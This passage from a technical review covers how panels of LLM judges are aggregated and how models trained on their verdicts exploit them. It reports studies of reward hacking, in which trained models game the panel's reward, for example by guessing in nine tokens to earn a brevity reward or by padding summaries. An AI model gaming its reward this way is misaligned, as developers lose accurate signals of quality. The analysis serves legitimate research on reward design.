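A judge's reversal rate, the share of its verdicts that change when the two answers swap places, sometimes seems to be an excellent guide to its quality. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* tested eight judges on LLMBar, a benchmark in which one answer follows the instructions better, and found a correlation of −0.96 between reversal rate and accuracy. The reversal rate was 32 percent for a very small Qwen model and 12 to 15 percent for the MiniMax models.

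Some of this relationship is automatic, because a judge who gives different verdicts in the two orders must be wrong in one of them. With a reversal rate of 32 percent, average accuracy across both orders cannot exceed 84 percent.

Reversals do less damage when the aim is to rank many items, because a reversal gives each item in the pair one win. Brocai and Becker (2026) argue in *Pair Difficulty Matters* that reversals on closely matched items are weak evidence that a judge is unreliable. In the Bradley–Terry model, if the log-odds that the better item wins are Δ, a verdict for the worse item is e^Δ times less likely than a verdict for the better one. That factor is about 1.2 when Δ is 0.2 and about 20 when Δ is 3.

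In one study, six small language models compared 200 texts for readability and 200 student essays for quality, seeing each pair in both orders. For each model and dataset, the researchers measured how often the model kept its verdict when the order was reversed and how well its ranking matched the human one. The correlation between these two measures was 0.56 across all pairs, 0.25 for the most closely matched pairs and 0.90 for the pairs furthest apart. Only the 0.90 correlation was statistically significant.

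The overall rate can be misleading. Gemma-3-4B kept its verdict on only 22 percent of the readability pairs and GPT-5.4-nano on 78 percent, yet their rankings matched the human one about equally well (0.68 and 0.69). Once Brocai and Becker counted reversed verdicts as ties, almost no full cycles remained for any judge. In most of the remaining inconsistencies, a judge found P and Q equal, and Q and R equal, but preferred P to R, which is reasonable if small differences add up.

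The correlations come from only 12 combinations of judge and dataset, so the exact differences between the correlations are uncertain. Finding distant pairs is also difficult in practice because it requires human ratings. A panel could use its own combined ranking instead, but it would then miss pairs that all the judges wrongly consider close.

### Finding individual wrong verdicts

*Can We Trust This Evaluation?* (Ba, Mancenido and Pan, October 2026) has the best comparison of signals for finding wrong verdicts. It studied panels of 5 to 17 LLM judges choosing between two answers. It gave each item a risk score without using labels, then used the labels to test whether items with wrong majority votes had higher scores.

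Vote entropy uses only the verdicts. Predictive entropy applies the same formula to the average of the judges' probabilities, and Dawid–Skene entropy applies it to the probability that the Dawid–Skene model assigns to an answer. Average uncertainty is one minus the probability each judge gives its chosen answer, averaged across judges.

Their own method, SCUR, starts with a model in which the log-odds that judge j prefers the first answer to item i are

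a_j·q_i + b_j + δ_c + κ_jc,

plus random error. Here q_i is the panel's shared preference, a_j is how strongly the judge follows it, and b_j is the judge's general tendency to favour the first answer. The other two terms are the effects of a changed condition c, such as a swapped order or a stricter rubric, on the whole panel and on judge j in particular.

SCUR predicts each judge's probability from the other judges' evaluations and calculates three quantities:

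- **U:** the entropy of the average prediction, which is high when the panel has no clear preference.
- **C:** the mismatch between the judges' probabilities and the predictions, which is also high when the judges are unsure.
- **S:** the change in probability that the model expects under other conditions.

It converts each quantity to a percentile z between 0 and 1 by comparing it with other unlabelled items. The risk is then

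1 − ∛((1 − z_U)(1 − z_C)(1 − z_S)),

so one extreme value is enough to make it high. On one item from Chatbot Arena, all the judges chose an answer that the human had rejected. The percentiles for U and C were unremarkable (0.65 and 0.48), but S was at the very top, and the risk was 0.97.

The next table shows the chance that a randomly chosen wrong verdict has a higher risk score than a randomly chosen right one (the AUROC, which is 0.5 for guessing). The last column gives the average error rate for the half of items with the lowest risk scores.

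| Signal | Chatbot Arena | HaluEval | MMLU | LLMBar | LLMEval² | Average | Errors in lowest-risk half (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vote entropy | 0.625 | 0.667 | 0.744 | 0.585 | 0.523 | 0.629 | 19.7 |
| Average uncertainty | 0.647 | 0.718 | 0.693 | 0.498 | 0.603 | 0.632 | 20.3 |
| Dawid–Skene entropy | 0.673 | 0.674 | 0.730 | 0.640 | 0.546 | 0.653 | 18.0 |
| Predictive entropy | 0.674 | 0.728 | 0.787 | 0.623 | 0.553 | 0.673 | 17.4 |
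| SCUR | 0.696 | 0.732 | 0.794 | 0.654 | 0.632 | 0.702 | 14.7 |

Across all items, the majority vote was wrong 26.9 percent of the time on average, and every signal improved on that baseline. Vote entropy did worst overall, partly because five judges can split only 5–0, 4–1 or 3–2, which makes it a coarse measure.

SCUR did best on every benchmark, but its advantage over predictive entropy was tiny on HaluEval and MMLU, where both used one verdict from each judge. On the other three benchmarks, only SCUR also used verdicts from swapped orders or changed rubrics, so some of its larger gains there may come from the extra judging. LLMBar and LLMEval² also had only 83 and 40 test items.

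Ba and colleagues also compared items on which the same judges had voted for each answer. Vote entropy and Dawid–Skene entropy cannot distinguish such items, so their AUROC is 0.5. Average uncertainty reached 0.621, predictive entropy 0.610 and SCUR 0.693. The judges' probabilities and their reactions to changed conditions can therefore help find errors that the votes alone do not reveal.

Even just knowing whether a vote was unanimous helps identify unreliable judgments. On MNLI, Kohli's panel was right about 90 percent of the time when unanimous, but only 63.1 percent of the time when any judge dissented. Reward models provide neither votes nor probabilities, so for a panel of them the natural substitute is the spread of their calibrated scores.

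### Using human scores to measure uncertainty

If some items have human scores, one can measure how much a judge's scores usually differ from them. Gupta and Kumar use this difference to give each new item a range of plausible human scores, which contains the actual human score at least 90 percent of the time on average. On a five-point scale, the ranges covered about three levels for relevance but nearly all five for fluency and consistency, so the judges' scores on those two criteria did little to narrow down the human score.

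The recommendation to send items with wide ranges to human raters is less useful than it seems, because the range extends the same distance from the score for every item a judge scores on a given criterion, except when the score is near an end of the scale, where the range is narrower. Across all criteria, the correlation between the width of the range and the judge's error was 0.58, but within single criteria it was between −0.01 and 0.34.

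The method is better at showing which criteria a judge cannot score reliably. But even for this purpose, it gives wide ranges to a judge who is always two points too severe, although adding two points would correct every score.

### When one judge disagrees

*A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (Akarajaradwong, Lertprasertphakorn et al., 2026) describes a real case much like judge C's. Three examiners scored 15 answers to questions modelled on the Thai bar exam. One examiner gave an answer 1 out of 10, while the others gave it 7 and 8. Agreement among the three was 0.36 on Krippendorff's α, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance-level agreement. Without the dissenting examiner, it was 0.76.

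The strongest disagreement in those figures, which suggest an unreliable examiner, came from only three answers, all of which reached the right conclusion without citing the decisive legal provision. The official grading rules do not specify how to score that omission. The dissenter applied a stricter reading of an unclear rule, and nothing in the rules shows that this reading was wrong. On the other 12 answers, agreement among the three examiners was 0.73.

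Adding LLM judges would have made the dissenting examiner look even less reliable. Of the 26 that scored the same answers, 22 scored the three disputed ones close to the majority, and none consistently took the strict view. A method that weights judges by agreement would count this as strong evidence against the examiner.

LLM judges can also agree with each other while disagreeing with experts. In *LitReview Arena* (2026), two LLM judges comparing literature reviews agreed with each other at a rate above 0.7 on every dimension, including those where they matched the experts poorly. The experts' own agreement rate on overall usefulness was 0.86, so taste alone does not explain their differences with the judges. The researchers suspect that both judges preferred polished writing to well-supported claims.

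A low correlation with the panel is therefore a reason to examine a judge's disagreements before reducing its weight. If the disagreements are scattered and change when the question is repeated, random error is the likely cause. If they are stable and involve items with a common feature, as in the Thai exam, it makes more sense to clarify the instructions and judge those items again. For judge C, that means checking whether other responses it ranked far below A and B's choices have the same flaw as P.

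## Whether a model trained on the combined verdict can exploit it

If a developer trains a model on the panel's verdicts, a weakness in the panel can affect everything the model later writes. Training makes highly rated responses more likely, so the model learns to produce whatever the panel overrates. This can lead to reward hacking, in which the measured reward rises without a matching rise in quality. Choosing the best of several responses also favours overrated ones, but the expected overrating grows only slowly with the number of candidates, whereas in training the model keeps generating new responses that exploit the panel's weaknesses further.

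### How GRPO uses a group of scores

Many developers train language and image models with group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). For each prompt, the model generates a group of responses, and each response i receives a reward r_i. GRPO then calculates the response's advantage,

A_i = (r_i − r̄) / s,

where r̄ and s are the mean and standard deviation of the group's rewards. It makes responses with positive advantages more likely and those with negative advantages less likely, with larger changes for larger advantages. Most versions also limit the size of each step or penalise moving far from the original model.

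If P, Q, R and S form one group, the three rules give these advantages:

| Reward | P | Q | R | S |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw mean | −1.05 | 1.48 | 0.35 | −0.78 |
| Mean z-score | 1.25 | 0.57 | −0.42 | −1.40 |
| Borda count | 0.65 | 1.09 | −0.22 | −1.53 |

Mean z-scores and Borda pick different winners, but both reward P and Q and penalize R and S. The choice of rule therefore matters less in training than in picking a single response. If P contains a mistake that only judge C noticed, training with either rule teaches the model to repeat it.

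### The argument for training on win rates

Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) argue in *Pref-GRPO* that dividing by the standard deviation causes reward hacking. They trained the image generator FLUX.1-dev with eight images per prompt. With the reward model HPSv2, scores kept rising while the colours became oversaturated, and quality collapsed after about 160 steps. With another reward model, UnifiedReward, the images became unnaturally dark.

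Their explanation is that a reward model often gives very similar scores to images made from the same prompt. The standard deviation s of those scores is then tiny, and dividing by it turns trivial differences into large advantages. They call this an "illusory advantage" and show that, for given deviations from the mean, the update size is proportional to 1/s. Training then pushes the generator toward differences that may be only noise or a bias of the reward model.

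Pref-GRPO has a reward model compare every pair of images in a group and uses each image's win rate as its reward. The best images have win rates near 1 and the worst near 0, so the rewards are spread much more widely than the original scores. GRPO then calculates advantages from the win rates in the usual way.

To separate the effect of win rates from that of the new reward model, Wang and colleagues also converted UnifiedReward's own scores into win rates. The table compares the results. UniGenBench and GenEval measure how well images match their prompts, and the last two columns are reward models' ratings of image quality.

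| Training reward | UniGenBench | GenEval | UnifiedReward | ImageReward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 61.30 | 62.92 | 3.04 | 1.27 |
| UnifiedReward scores | 63.62 | 67.28 | 3.14 | 1.38 |
| Win rates from UnifiedReward scores | 64.32 | 68.13 | 3.20 | 1.39 |
| Win rates from direct comparisons (Pref-GRPO) | 69.46 | 70.53 | 3.26 | 1.44 |

A model trained with Pref-GRPO scored 5.84 points higher on UniGenBench than one trained on UnifiedReward's scores. The largest gains were in rendering text (from 34.4 to 47.1) and logical reasoning (from 32.1 to 44.1). When Wang and colleagues added noise by reversing a random 10 percent of the comparisons during training, the UniGenBench score fell only to 67.92.

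Converting the old reward model's scores into win rates added only 0.70 points, so most of the improvement came from the new reward model. However, the sample images show much less darkening after the conversion, and Wang and colleagues conclude that relative comparisons are the main reason training became more stable.

The benchmark figures are weaker evidence that converting scores to win rates prevented reward hacking. A model that hacks UnifiedReward should get high scores from it, but the model trained on those scores got 3.14, less than the 3.20 of the model trained on win rates. Some of the benefit may have come from more effective training rather than from preventing reward hacking.

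### Win rates inflate trivial gaps too

Wang and colleagues are right that GRPO inflates trivial gaps. Suppose a reward model gives four images scores of 0.801, 0.800, 0.800 and 0.799. The standard deviation is about 0.0007, and the advantages are 1.41, 0, 0 and −1.41. Scores of 9, 5, 5 and 1 have a standard deviation of 2.83 but produce the same advantages.

But win rates have the same problem, because GRPO divides by the standard deviation, which removes their wider spread. With ties counted as half a win, both groups have win rates of 1, 0.5, 0.5 and 0. Subtracting the mean of 0.5 and dividing by the standard deviation of 0.35 again gives 1.41, 0, 0 and −1.41. Pref-GRPO's formula gives no credit for ties, so the figures differ, but they are still the same for both groups.

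With eight images and no ties, win rates always produce the same advantages, from 1.53 for the best image to −1.53 for the worst. A group of nearly identical images therefore has as much influence on training as a group in which some are excellent and others terrible.

A more direct remedy is to skip dividing by the standard deviation, as a variant called Dr. GRPO does. The advantages would then be 0.001, 0, 0 and −0.001 for the first group and 4, 0, 0 and −4 for the second. This works only with scores, since win rates would still give both groups 0.5, 0, 0 and −0.5. If trivial gaps have too much influence, that is a reason to keep the score gaps and stop rescaling them. But the scores would need to be comparable across prompts, or prompts with a wide range of scores would dominate training.

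### What might explain the smaller drift

GRPO rescales both scores and win rates, so the squared advantages in a group add up to the same total in either case, though that total can be split differently among the images. With only two images, even this difference disappears. *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (Gao, Shi and colleagues, 2026) notes that dividing by the standard deviation then keeps only the sign of the difference between the rewards.

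In larger groups, win rates limit the influence of one extreme score. Suppose a reward model scores one image 0.90 and the other seven at even intervals from 0.800 to 0.806. Training on scores gives the first image an advantage of 2.64 and all the others small negative advantages. Training on win rates reduces the first image's advantage to 1.53 and raises the next best image's to 1.09. If UnifiedReward gave a very dark image an exceptionally high score, training on win rates would reinforce similar images less strongly than training on scores would.

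This explanation would fit the gains that Fan and colleagues got from clipping extreme rubric scores, but the Pref-GRPO experiment does not test it. A direct test would train on UnifiedReward's scores with the largest advantages capped at 1.53. Wang and colleagues object that clipping only reduces the size of the updates and still trains the model on unreliable scores. Training on win rates derived from those scores has the same problem. If UnifiedReward consistently prefers darker images, those images will also win more comparisons, so using win rates may only slow the drift toward them.

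### Win rates always have the same average

Gao and colleagues study rewards that depend on the other responses in a group. They show that GRPO then trains each response to beat the others, even if the developer wants to improve the group as a whole. With K responses and no division by the standard deviation, the expected update follows the gradient of

own reward − (effect on the other responses' rewards) / (K − 1).

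If each comparison gives one response a win and the other a loss, or gives each half a win, the win rates always average one half, so any gain for one response is an equal total loss for the rest. The expression therefore becomes the response's own win rate multiplied by K/(K − 1), or 8/7 for a group of eight. Gao and colleagues call this "harmless alone", because multiplying the only reward by a constant changes just the step size.

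The multiplier matters more when a developer combines win rates with another reward, because the win rates then count for more than intended. They count for 14 percent more with eight responses and twice as much with two. Wang and colleagues added scores from CLIP, a model that measures how well an image matches its prompt, to Pref-GRPO. The score on UniGenBench rose from 69.46 to 70.02, but UnifiedReward's quality rating fell from 3.26 to 3.18. The exact multiplier may not apply to their experiment, because they divided by the standard deviation.

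Because the average win rate is fixed, a graph of it stays flat whether the responses are improving or getting worse, so developers need a separate measure of quality. For the same reason, a training method that aims to raise the whole group's reward cannot learn anything from win rates alone.

Gao and colleagues' own method, Team-GRPO, has that aim and is intended for rewards such as diversity, where a response can help the group by being different. In one experiment, they trained a language model to reproduce the range of answers that people in various countries gave to survey questions. With two responses per question, GRPO raised the squared error from 0.20 to 0.49 because the model settled on the majority answer, while Team-GRPO lowered it to 0.08.

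Comparing each response with a fixed set of reference answers, rather than with the rest of its group, allows the average win rate to rise. But a response can still win without being acceptable. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a response that begins with a refusal and then provides harmful instructions. It may beat a response that provides them immediately, but it is still unsafe.

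### Taking the lowest score or penalising disagreement

Score-based aggregation can also be made harder to exploit. A panel can use the lowest score any judge gives, or subtract the standard deviation of the judges' scores from their mean. A response then needs broad support to earn a high reward, so fooling one judge is not enough.

In the example, the lowest z-scores are −1.34 for P, −0.24 for Q, −0.56 for R and −0.93 for S. Using the minimum moves P from first place to last because C's low score alone sets its reward. Subtracting the standard deviation puts P third, behind Q and R. The median puts P first because it leaves out C's low score. The conservative rules protect the model if C has found a real mistake, but also let an unreliable judge veto a good response.

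Taking the lowest score also requires calibration. With raw scores, the minimum always comes from judge B, whose rewards run from −1 to 3, so A and C have no influence. Similarly, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) point out in *Helping or Herding?* that rewards from models trained on comparisons include an arbitrary constant that can differ from prompt to prompt, so minimums and medians across models can be meaningless. They dealt with this by penalising reward models during training if the rewards for a pair of responses did not sum to about zero.

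In 2023, Coste and colleagues used experiments with synthetic preference labels to argue that panels of reward models defend effectively against reward hacking. Eisenstein and colleagues used human preferences and found that panels reduced reward hacking but did not eliminate it.

In one study, researchers trained 25 reward models for each task and model size, starting from five separately pretrained language models. On a summarisation task, they used the largest of these reward models to choose the best of many summaries. A still larger reward model then compared the chosen summary with one from the original system. It preferred the chosen summary 85.3 percent of the time when a single reward model had made the choice, 87.3 percent when five reward models built on the same pretrained model had made it together, and 90 percent when the five were built on different pretrained models.

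The choice of aggregation rule made little difference. The mean was usually the best rule or close to it, and the minimum was generally worse than the others. Penalising disagreement and taking the minimum were slightly better than the mean only with smaller reward models on the summarisation task. Afrin and Shihab later ran a test on mathematics problems and also found no reliable advantage for conservative rules over the mean.

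When Eisenstein and colleagues trained models on the panel's mean reward, several hacks survived:

- **Assistant responses:** About half became lists, compared with about 8 percent of the responses in the preference data.
- **Summaries trained for quality:** They doubled in length and copied more from the source.
- **Summaries trained for factual accuracy:** They became shorter and left out numbers.

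Every reward model on the panel rewarded these changes, so conservative rules would probably have offered little protection. Training can move a model far from the responses the judges were trained on, and all the judges may then make the same mistake, leaving no disagreement to penalise. The hacking was also easier to see when the evaluator was a separate language model than when it was the larger reward model, which was trained on the same preference data as the panel.

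### Why training magnifies shared errors

Monteiro Paes and colleagues explain mathematically why such errors can do so much damage. They consider training that maximises reward minus λ times the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the new model has moved from the original. The ideal result gives response y a probability proportional to

π₀(y) · exp(r(y)/λ),

where π₀(y) is its probability under the original model and r(y) is the reward. If the panel overrates a response by one point, its probability relative to correctly rated responses is exp(1/λ) times too high. That factor is 2.7 when λ is 1, but 148 when λ is 0.2. The harder one trains, the more a small error matters.

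They also prove that averaging more reward models in training helps only with errors that the models do not share. If the errors are independent and average zero for each response, the gap in quality between the ideally trained model and one trained on a perfect reward shrinks in proportion to 1/√n for n reward models. The proof covers only the mean, so it does not rule out a benefit from conservative rules.

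Monteiro Paes and colleagues trace part of the problem to training reward models on which of two responses people preferred, without recording how strong the preference was. A reward model can therefore predict every preference correctly and still give rewards that are far too large or small. The researchers suggest also collecting the strength of preferences, which is an argument for keeping score gaps at an earlier stage.

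### Capping high scores

Another defence is to give less credit for raising a score that is already high. In *Multi-Reward Hacking*, Li, Woo and colleagues (2026) mention a 2024 method by Zihao Wang and colleagues that combines rewards after a log-sigmoid transformation. The function is

log(1 / (1 + e^(−x))).

The log-sigmoid of x never rises above zero. Increasing x from −3 to 0 adds 2.36 to the result, but increasing it from 3 to 6 adds only 0.05. If x is each judge's score minus the score of an acceptable response, raising one judge's very high score cannot make up for another's very low one.

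GRPO partly undoes this cap. Suppose four responses score 3, 4, 5 and 6. Without the cap, their advantages are −1.34, −0.45, 0.45 and 1.34. The capped scores are all between −0.05 and zero, but GRPO divides by their tiny standard deviation, which produces advantages of −1.64, 0.05, 0.68 and 0.92. The cap was meant to make gains at this level almost irrelevant, and it would work better without the division, which leaves the highest score with about two thirds of its uncapped advantage.

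Capping also does not stop a model from choosing the easiest way to earn a reward, which is the problem Li and colleagues investigate.

### When one reward is easier to earn

Li and colleagues trained language models on mathematics problems with two rewards, one for a correct answer and one for a response of fewer than 200 tokens (units of text, often parts of words). A response could earn both. The table gives results for Qwen3-4B, a small open-weight model. Pass@4 is the share of problems the model answered correctly in at least one of four attempts.

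| Training reward | Pass@4 | Average length (tokens) |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 0.076 | 497 |
| Correctness only | 0.634 | 310 |
| Sum of the two rewards | 0.220 | 9 |
| 90% correctness, 10% brevity | 0.213 | 9 |
| Lower of the two rewards | 0.219 | 9 |
| Sum of separately normalised rewards | 0.217 | 9 |
| Brevity rewarded only if correct | 0.581 | 175 |

Under most of these rules, the model stopped working out the problems and guessed in about nine tokens. Rewarding brevity only when the answer was correct avoided this. Compared with training on correctness alone, it shortened responses by 44 percent and lowered pass@4 by about five percentage points.

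A model trained on the sum of a correctness reward and a brevity reward can learn to favor brevity because it can earn that reward more reliably. Suppose brief responses always earn the brevity reward and are correct 10 percent of the time, while careful responses are correct 91 percent of the time and brief 10 percent of the time. With one point for each reward, brief responses earn 1.10 points on average and careful ones 1.01. Li and colleagues prove that, in a simplified model of GRPO, training then leads to only brief responses, even if careful ones are initially more common.

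The result covers every rule that treats the two rewards alike, gives more for earning one than for earning none, and never gives less for earning both. A log-sigmoid cap applied equally to both rewards meets these conditions. Dropping the standard deviation does not help either, because the proof also covers Dr. GRPO, which drops it and reached only 0.212 in the experiment.

Giving brevity a low weight does not reliably limit its influence, because of the division discussed earlier. If no response in a group is correct, the weighted rewards are all 0 or 0.1. GRPO rescales them, so a brief response gets as large an advantage as if brevity had full weight. Inflating small gaps is a problem here, but converting the rewards to win rates would not fix it, because the advantages would be the same.

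### Separate normalisation and rank sums

Normalising each reward within the group and then adding the results is the training equivalent of averaging z-scores. The proof does not cover this method, because a rare success gets a larger z-score than a common one, but the table shows that it failed in experiments.

It can fail, for example, when a group contains one long correct response, one long wrong response and six short wrong ones. The long correct response gets an advantage of 0.91, the long wrong one −2.11 and each short one 0.20. The two long responses have a combined advantage of −1.20, so the update moves the model towards short responses even though the correct response has a large z-score for correctness.

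Li and colleagues' definition of an aggregation rule also excludes rank sums, because it calculates a response's reward from its own scores, while a response's rank also depends on the other responses. But when both rewards are either 0 or 1, the result still applies to the Borda count. If m of n responses get a reward of 1, each of them gets n − m points for wins and (m − 1)/2 for ties. Each of the others gets (n − m − 1)/2 points for ties. The difference is n/2 for any m.

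When scores have only two levels, the Borda count is the sum of the rewards multiplied by n/2, plus a constant for the group. GRPO removes both the multiplier and the constant, so the Borda count and the sum produce identical advantages. With more than two levels, the advantages can differ, and the proof does not cover rank sums in that case.

A panel's judges are supposed to assess the same quality, rather than separate ones such as correctness and brevity. But the same problem can arise if one judge gives high scores more easily than the others. If judge A reliably rewards a confident tone, while B and C reward only responses that solve a difficult problem, the easiest way to raise the combined reward may be to sound confident.

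### Choosing which reward must come first

Trust-anchored gating is the method that rewarded brevity only for correct answers. It uses one reward as the anchor and gives no credit to a response that doesn't earn the anchor. With two rewards and the experiment's settings, a response gets 0 without the anchor, 0.5 with the anchor alone and 1 with both. In the earlier example, careful responses would average 0.51 points and brief ones 0.10.

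Li and colleagues chose the anchor by briefly training the original model on each reward separately and selecting the reward that changed the model least. They reasoned that easily exploited rewards cause large, sudden changes in behaviour. On the Qwen models, training on the secondary reward changed the model 2.8 to 23 times as much as training on correctness, so correctness became the anchor every time.

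This is encouraging, but correctness was an unusually good anchor because Li and colleagues could check it against known answers or by running tests on programs. For open-ended writing, the reward that changes the model least could be one that favors what the model already tends to write. Without a trustworthy anchor, the panel's designers would still have to decide which judge deserves priority.

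### Irrelevant features sway comparisons more than scores

The form of a judge's verdict may also affect how easily a model can exploit it. Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, tested four open-weight LLM judges on conversations from MT-Bench. They told another language model to rewrite the response that a judge had liked less so that it sounded more assertive, more elaborate or more flattering, but to keep its factual content, including any errors. The table shows how often the judges then switched to the rewritten response.

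| Change to the response | Direct comparison (%) | Separate scores (%) |
|---|---|---|
| More assertive | 35.5 | 9.0 |
| More elaborate | 35.2 | 9.3 |
| More flattering | 34.9 | 9.7 |

Some switches may reflect real improvements in clarity, since rewriting a response can change more than its tone. A neutral rewrite would have helped separate the two effects. But Tripathi and colleagues found the same pattern in a more controlled test of whether responses followed formatting instructions. When they gave a more assertive tone to responses that broke one or two instructions, direct comparisons became much less accurate, while scores stayed about as accurate.

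When two responses followed the instructions equally well, judges also gave them the same score 85 to 93 percent of the time, but called them equal in only 2 to 7 percent of direct comparisons. This difference could matter a great deal in GRPO, where all the advantages are zero if every response in a group has the same score, so the model learns nothing from that group. If a judge instead picks winners by tone, the advantages are full-sized and train the model towards that tone. Breaking tied scores with tiny differences in a judge's probabilities could cause the same problem.

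These results don't necessarily contradict Pref-GRPO's success with direct comparisons. Tripathi and colleagues tested general-purpose language models on text and trained no model against them, while Wang and colleagues used a specialised reward model on images. The Tripathi study also concerns how judges give their verdicts, not whether a panel should combine ranks or scores. A developer can ask each judge to score each output separately and then convert the scores to ranks, which limits the influence of extreme scores without asking the judge to choose between two styles.

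## Whether judges and contestants can manipulate the result

People who care about the result can deliberately exploit a panel's weaknesses, whereas a model in training does so without planning to. Judges can vote strategically, meaning they misreport their evaluations to change the result. Contestants can change which items the panel compares.

The company that supplies a reward model may have a stake in who wins, even though the model itself does not. Human labellers may also want a model to share their opinions. How far they can manipulate the result depends partly on the aggregation rule.

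### Misreporting a ranking

Under Borda, Q beats P by 7 to 6 when every judge is honest. Judge A, whose true favourite is P, can reverse this by falsely ranking Q, the main rival, last and reporting P, R, S, Q.

| Reports | P | Q | R | S | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All honest | 6 | 7 | 4 | 1 | Q |
| A moves Q to last place | 6 | 5 | 5 | 2 | P |
| A and B both move Q to last place | 6 | 3 | 6 | 3 | P and R tie |
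| A moves Q to last place, C puts R first | 6 | 4 | 6 | 2 | P and R tie |

The trick is risky. If B tries it too, R ties for first place, although no judge thinks R is the best response. C can also counter A's move by ranking R ahead of Q, which stops P from winning outright.

A rule is strategyproof if no judge can ever get a result it prefers by misreporting. Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite proved independently, in 1973 and 1975, that very few rank-based rules have this property. Their theorem covers every rule that meets three conditions:

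- It always picks exactly one winner and doesn't use chance.
- It accepts any ranking from any judge.
- At least three different items can win.

Such a rule either has a dictator, whose favourite among the possible winners always wins, or gives some judge a reason to misreport for at least one combination of rankings.

That combination may be rare. In the example, Kemeny's and Copeland's rules both elect P, and no judge can gain by lying, because P is already the favourite of judges A and B, and C cannot stop P from beating every other response by 2 to 1.

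Judges can manipulate the same rules when majorities form a cycle, as with the earlier orders P > Q > R, Q > R > P and R > P > Q. Kemeny's rule then ties the three items. If the tie-break favours P, the second judge gets its least preferred item. By reporting R > Q > P instead, that judge makes R the majority winner against both others and gets its second choice.

Dropping one of the theorem's conditions can remove the incentive to misreport. With only two items, a majority vote is strategyproof, because voting for the item a judge likes less can never help the one that judge prefers. A rule that uses chance can also be strategyproof. Under random dictatorship, the main example in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026), a randomly chosen judge picks the winner. A judge's report matters only when that judge is chosen, so the judge gains nothing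 by misreporting. P would win two times in three and Q one time in three, which is a serious drawback if C is careless.

### Misreporting scores

Comparable scores can avoid Arrow's theorem, but they do not prevent strategic voting. Gibbard's 1973 proof applies to any procedure that doesn't use chance, whether participants report rankings, scores or anything else. If at least three outcomes are possible and nobody is a dictator, some participant can have preferences for which no single report is best regardless of what the others do. A judge with such preferences has to guess what the others will report before choosing its own scores.

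How much influence a judge can gain still varies greatly between score-based rules. Under raw means, C decides alone. A and B together give P 12 points and Q 4, so C can elect Q by scoring it more than 8 points above P on its 100-point scale. C could elect R or S almost as easily. A cannot prevent this, because its scale allows a gap of at most 9 points. But B's rewards have no upper limit, so anyone able to falsify them could report 1,000 for P and take the decision away from C.

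Z-scores remove this advantage. The squares of a judge's z-scores for n items always add up to n, so the gap between the judge's z-scores for any two items cannot exceed √(2n), which is 2.83 for four responses. A and B together favour P over Q by 3.79, and over R and S by more, so C cannot stop P from winning, whatever scores it reports. C's honest scores already give Q a lead of 2.68 over P, close to the maximum.

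A closer contest is easier to manipulate. If A's true scores were 9, 8, 3 and 2, Q would win under z-scores. A could make P win by reporting 10, 2, 6 and 6 instead, which raises A's reported preference for P over Q from 0.33 standard deviations to the maximum of 2.83.

The limit also rises with the number of items. With 50 items it is 10, which a judge can reach by giving one item a high score, its rival a low score, and every other item the score halfway between the two. A judge who honestly spreads its scores across all 50 items has much less influence on that pair.

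### Medians and trimmed means

The median is harder to manipulate than the mean, at least when judges care about an item's final score. Suppose three judges honestly give an item 4, 5 and 7, and each wants the panel's score to be as close as possible to their own. If the panel uses the mean, the third judge can raise the result from 5.3 to 6.3 by reporting 10 instead of 7. If it uses the median, the result stays at 5 when the third judge reports 5 or more, and any lower report moves it further from 7. Similarly, the first judge can't bring the median closer to 4, and the second already has the result they want.

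The argument works because each judge's preferences over the final score are single-peaked, the restriction that also prevents majority cycles. The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem therefore does not apply, since it assumes that judges may rank the outcomes in any order. Hervé Moulin studied strategyproof rules for single-peaked preferences in 1980.

The protection can disappear when the scores are used to choose between items:

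| Item | Judge 1 | Judge 2 | Judge 3 | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 8 | 6 | 5 | 6 |
| Q | 7 | 4 | 9 | 7 |

Q wins, although judge 1 prefers P. If judge 1 gives Q a zero, Q's median falls to 4 and P wins. Judge 1 no longer cares how accurate Q's score is, so the earlier argument for honesty fails.

A trimmed mean that drops the highest and lowest scores limits the damage from one dishonest judge but still rewards some exaggeration. With three judges, it is the same as the median. With five honest scores of 3, 5, 6, 7 and 9, the trimmed mean is 6. The judge who gave 7 can raise it to 6.67 by reporting 10, because the 10 is then dropped instead of the 9. Reporting 1,000 would have no further effect on the trimmed mean, but it would raise the plain mean above 200.

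In the running example, using medians would give C almost no influence. If the other judges' z-scores stay fixed, C can move P's median only between 1.67 and 1.69. This limits the harm if C is dishonest, but it also means the panel would ignore C if P really did contain a mistake. Medians also don't protect against a dishonest majority.

The median can also be less precise than the mean when all the judges are honest. If three judges have independent, normally distributed errors of the same size, the variance of their median is about 35 percent higher than that of their mean. For a large panel, the difference approaches 57 percent. In Ahn's tests of LLM panels, the trimmed mean did better than the median on every benchmark, so trimming seems to protect against manipulation with less loss of accuracy when a panel has enough judges for it.

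### Strategyproof learning from human feedback

A successful lie matters more when developers train a model on the judges' preferences, because it can affect many responses. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) studies labellers who compare responses and want the trained model to serve their own preferences. Each labeller's reward is a weighted sum of a response's features, and the developer wants to maximise the average reward across labellers.

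One of their examples has two labellers and two features. Labeller 1 values only the first feature and labeller 2 only the second. Response a contains half a unit of each, and response b contains three quarters of a unit of the first and none of the second. If both labellers report honestly, a wins with a total reward of 1, against 0.75 for b. But labeller 1 can pretend to dislike the second feature as much as labeller 2 likes it. The two reports then cancel out on that feature, b wins, and labeller 1's reward rises from 0.5 to 0.75.

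Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that, under one existing method, a single strategic labeller can make the trained model almost arbitrarily bad in the worst case. The labeller does this by claiming to care strongly about a feature that nobody cares about.

With k labellers, any method that fully prevents manipulation (a strategyproof method) can end up with no more than 1/k of the best achievable average reward, however much data it has. The proof relies on the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem. A strategyproof method must behave as if it followed one labeller or always chose between the same two options, and for some sets of preferences either is terrible for almost everyone. This is a worst case, so it doesn't mean that a panel of three would normally lose two thirds of the achievable reward.

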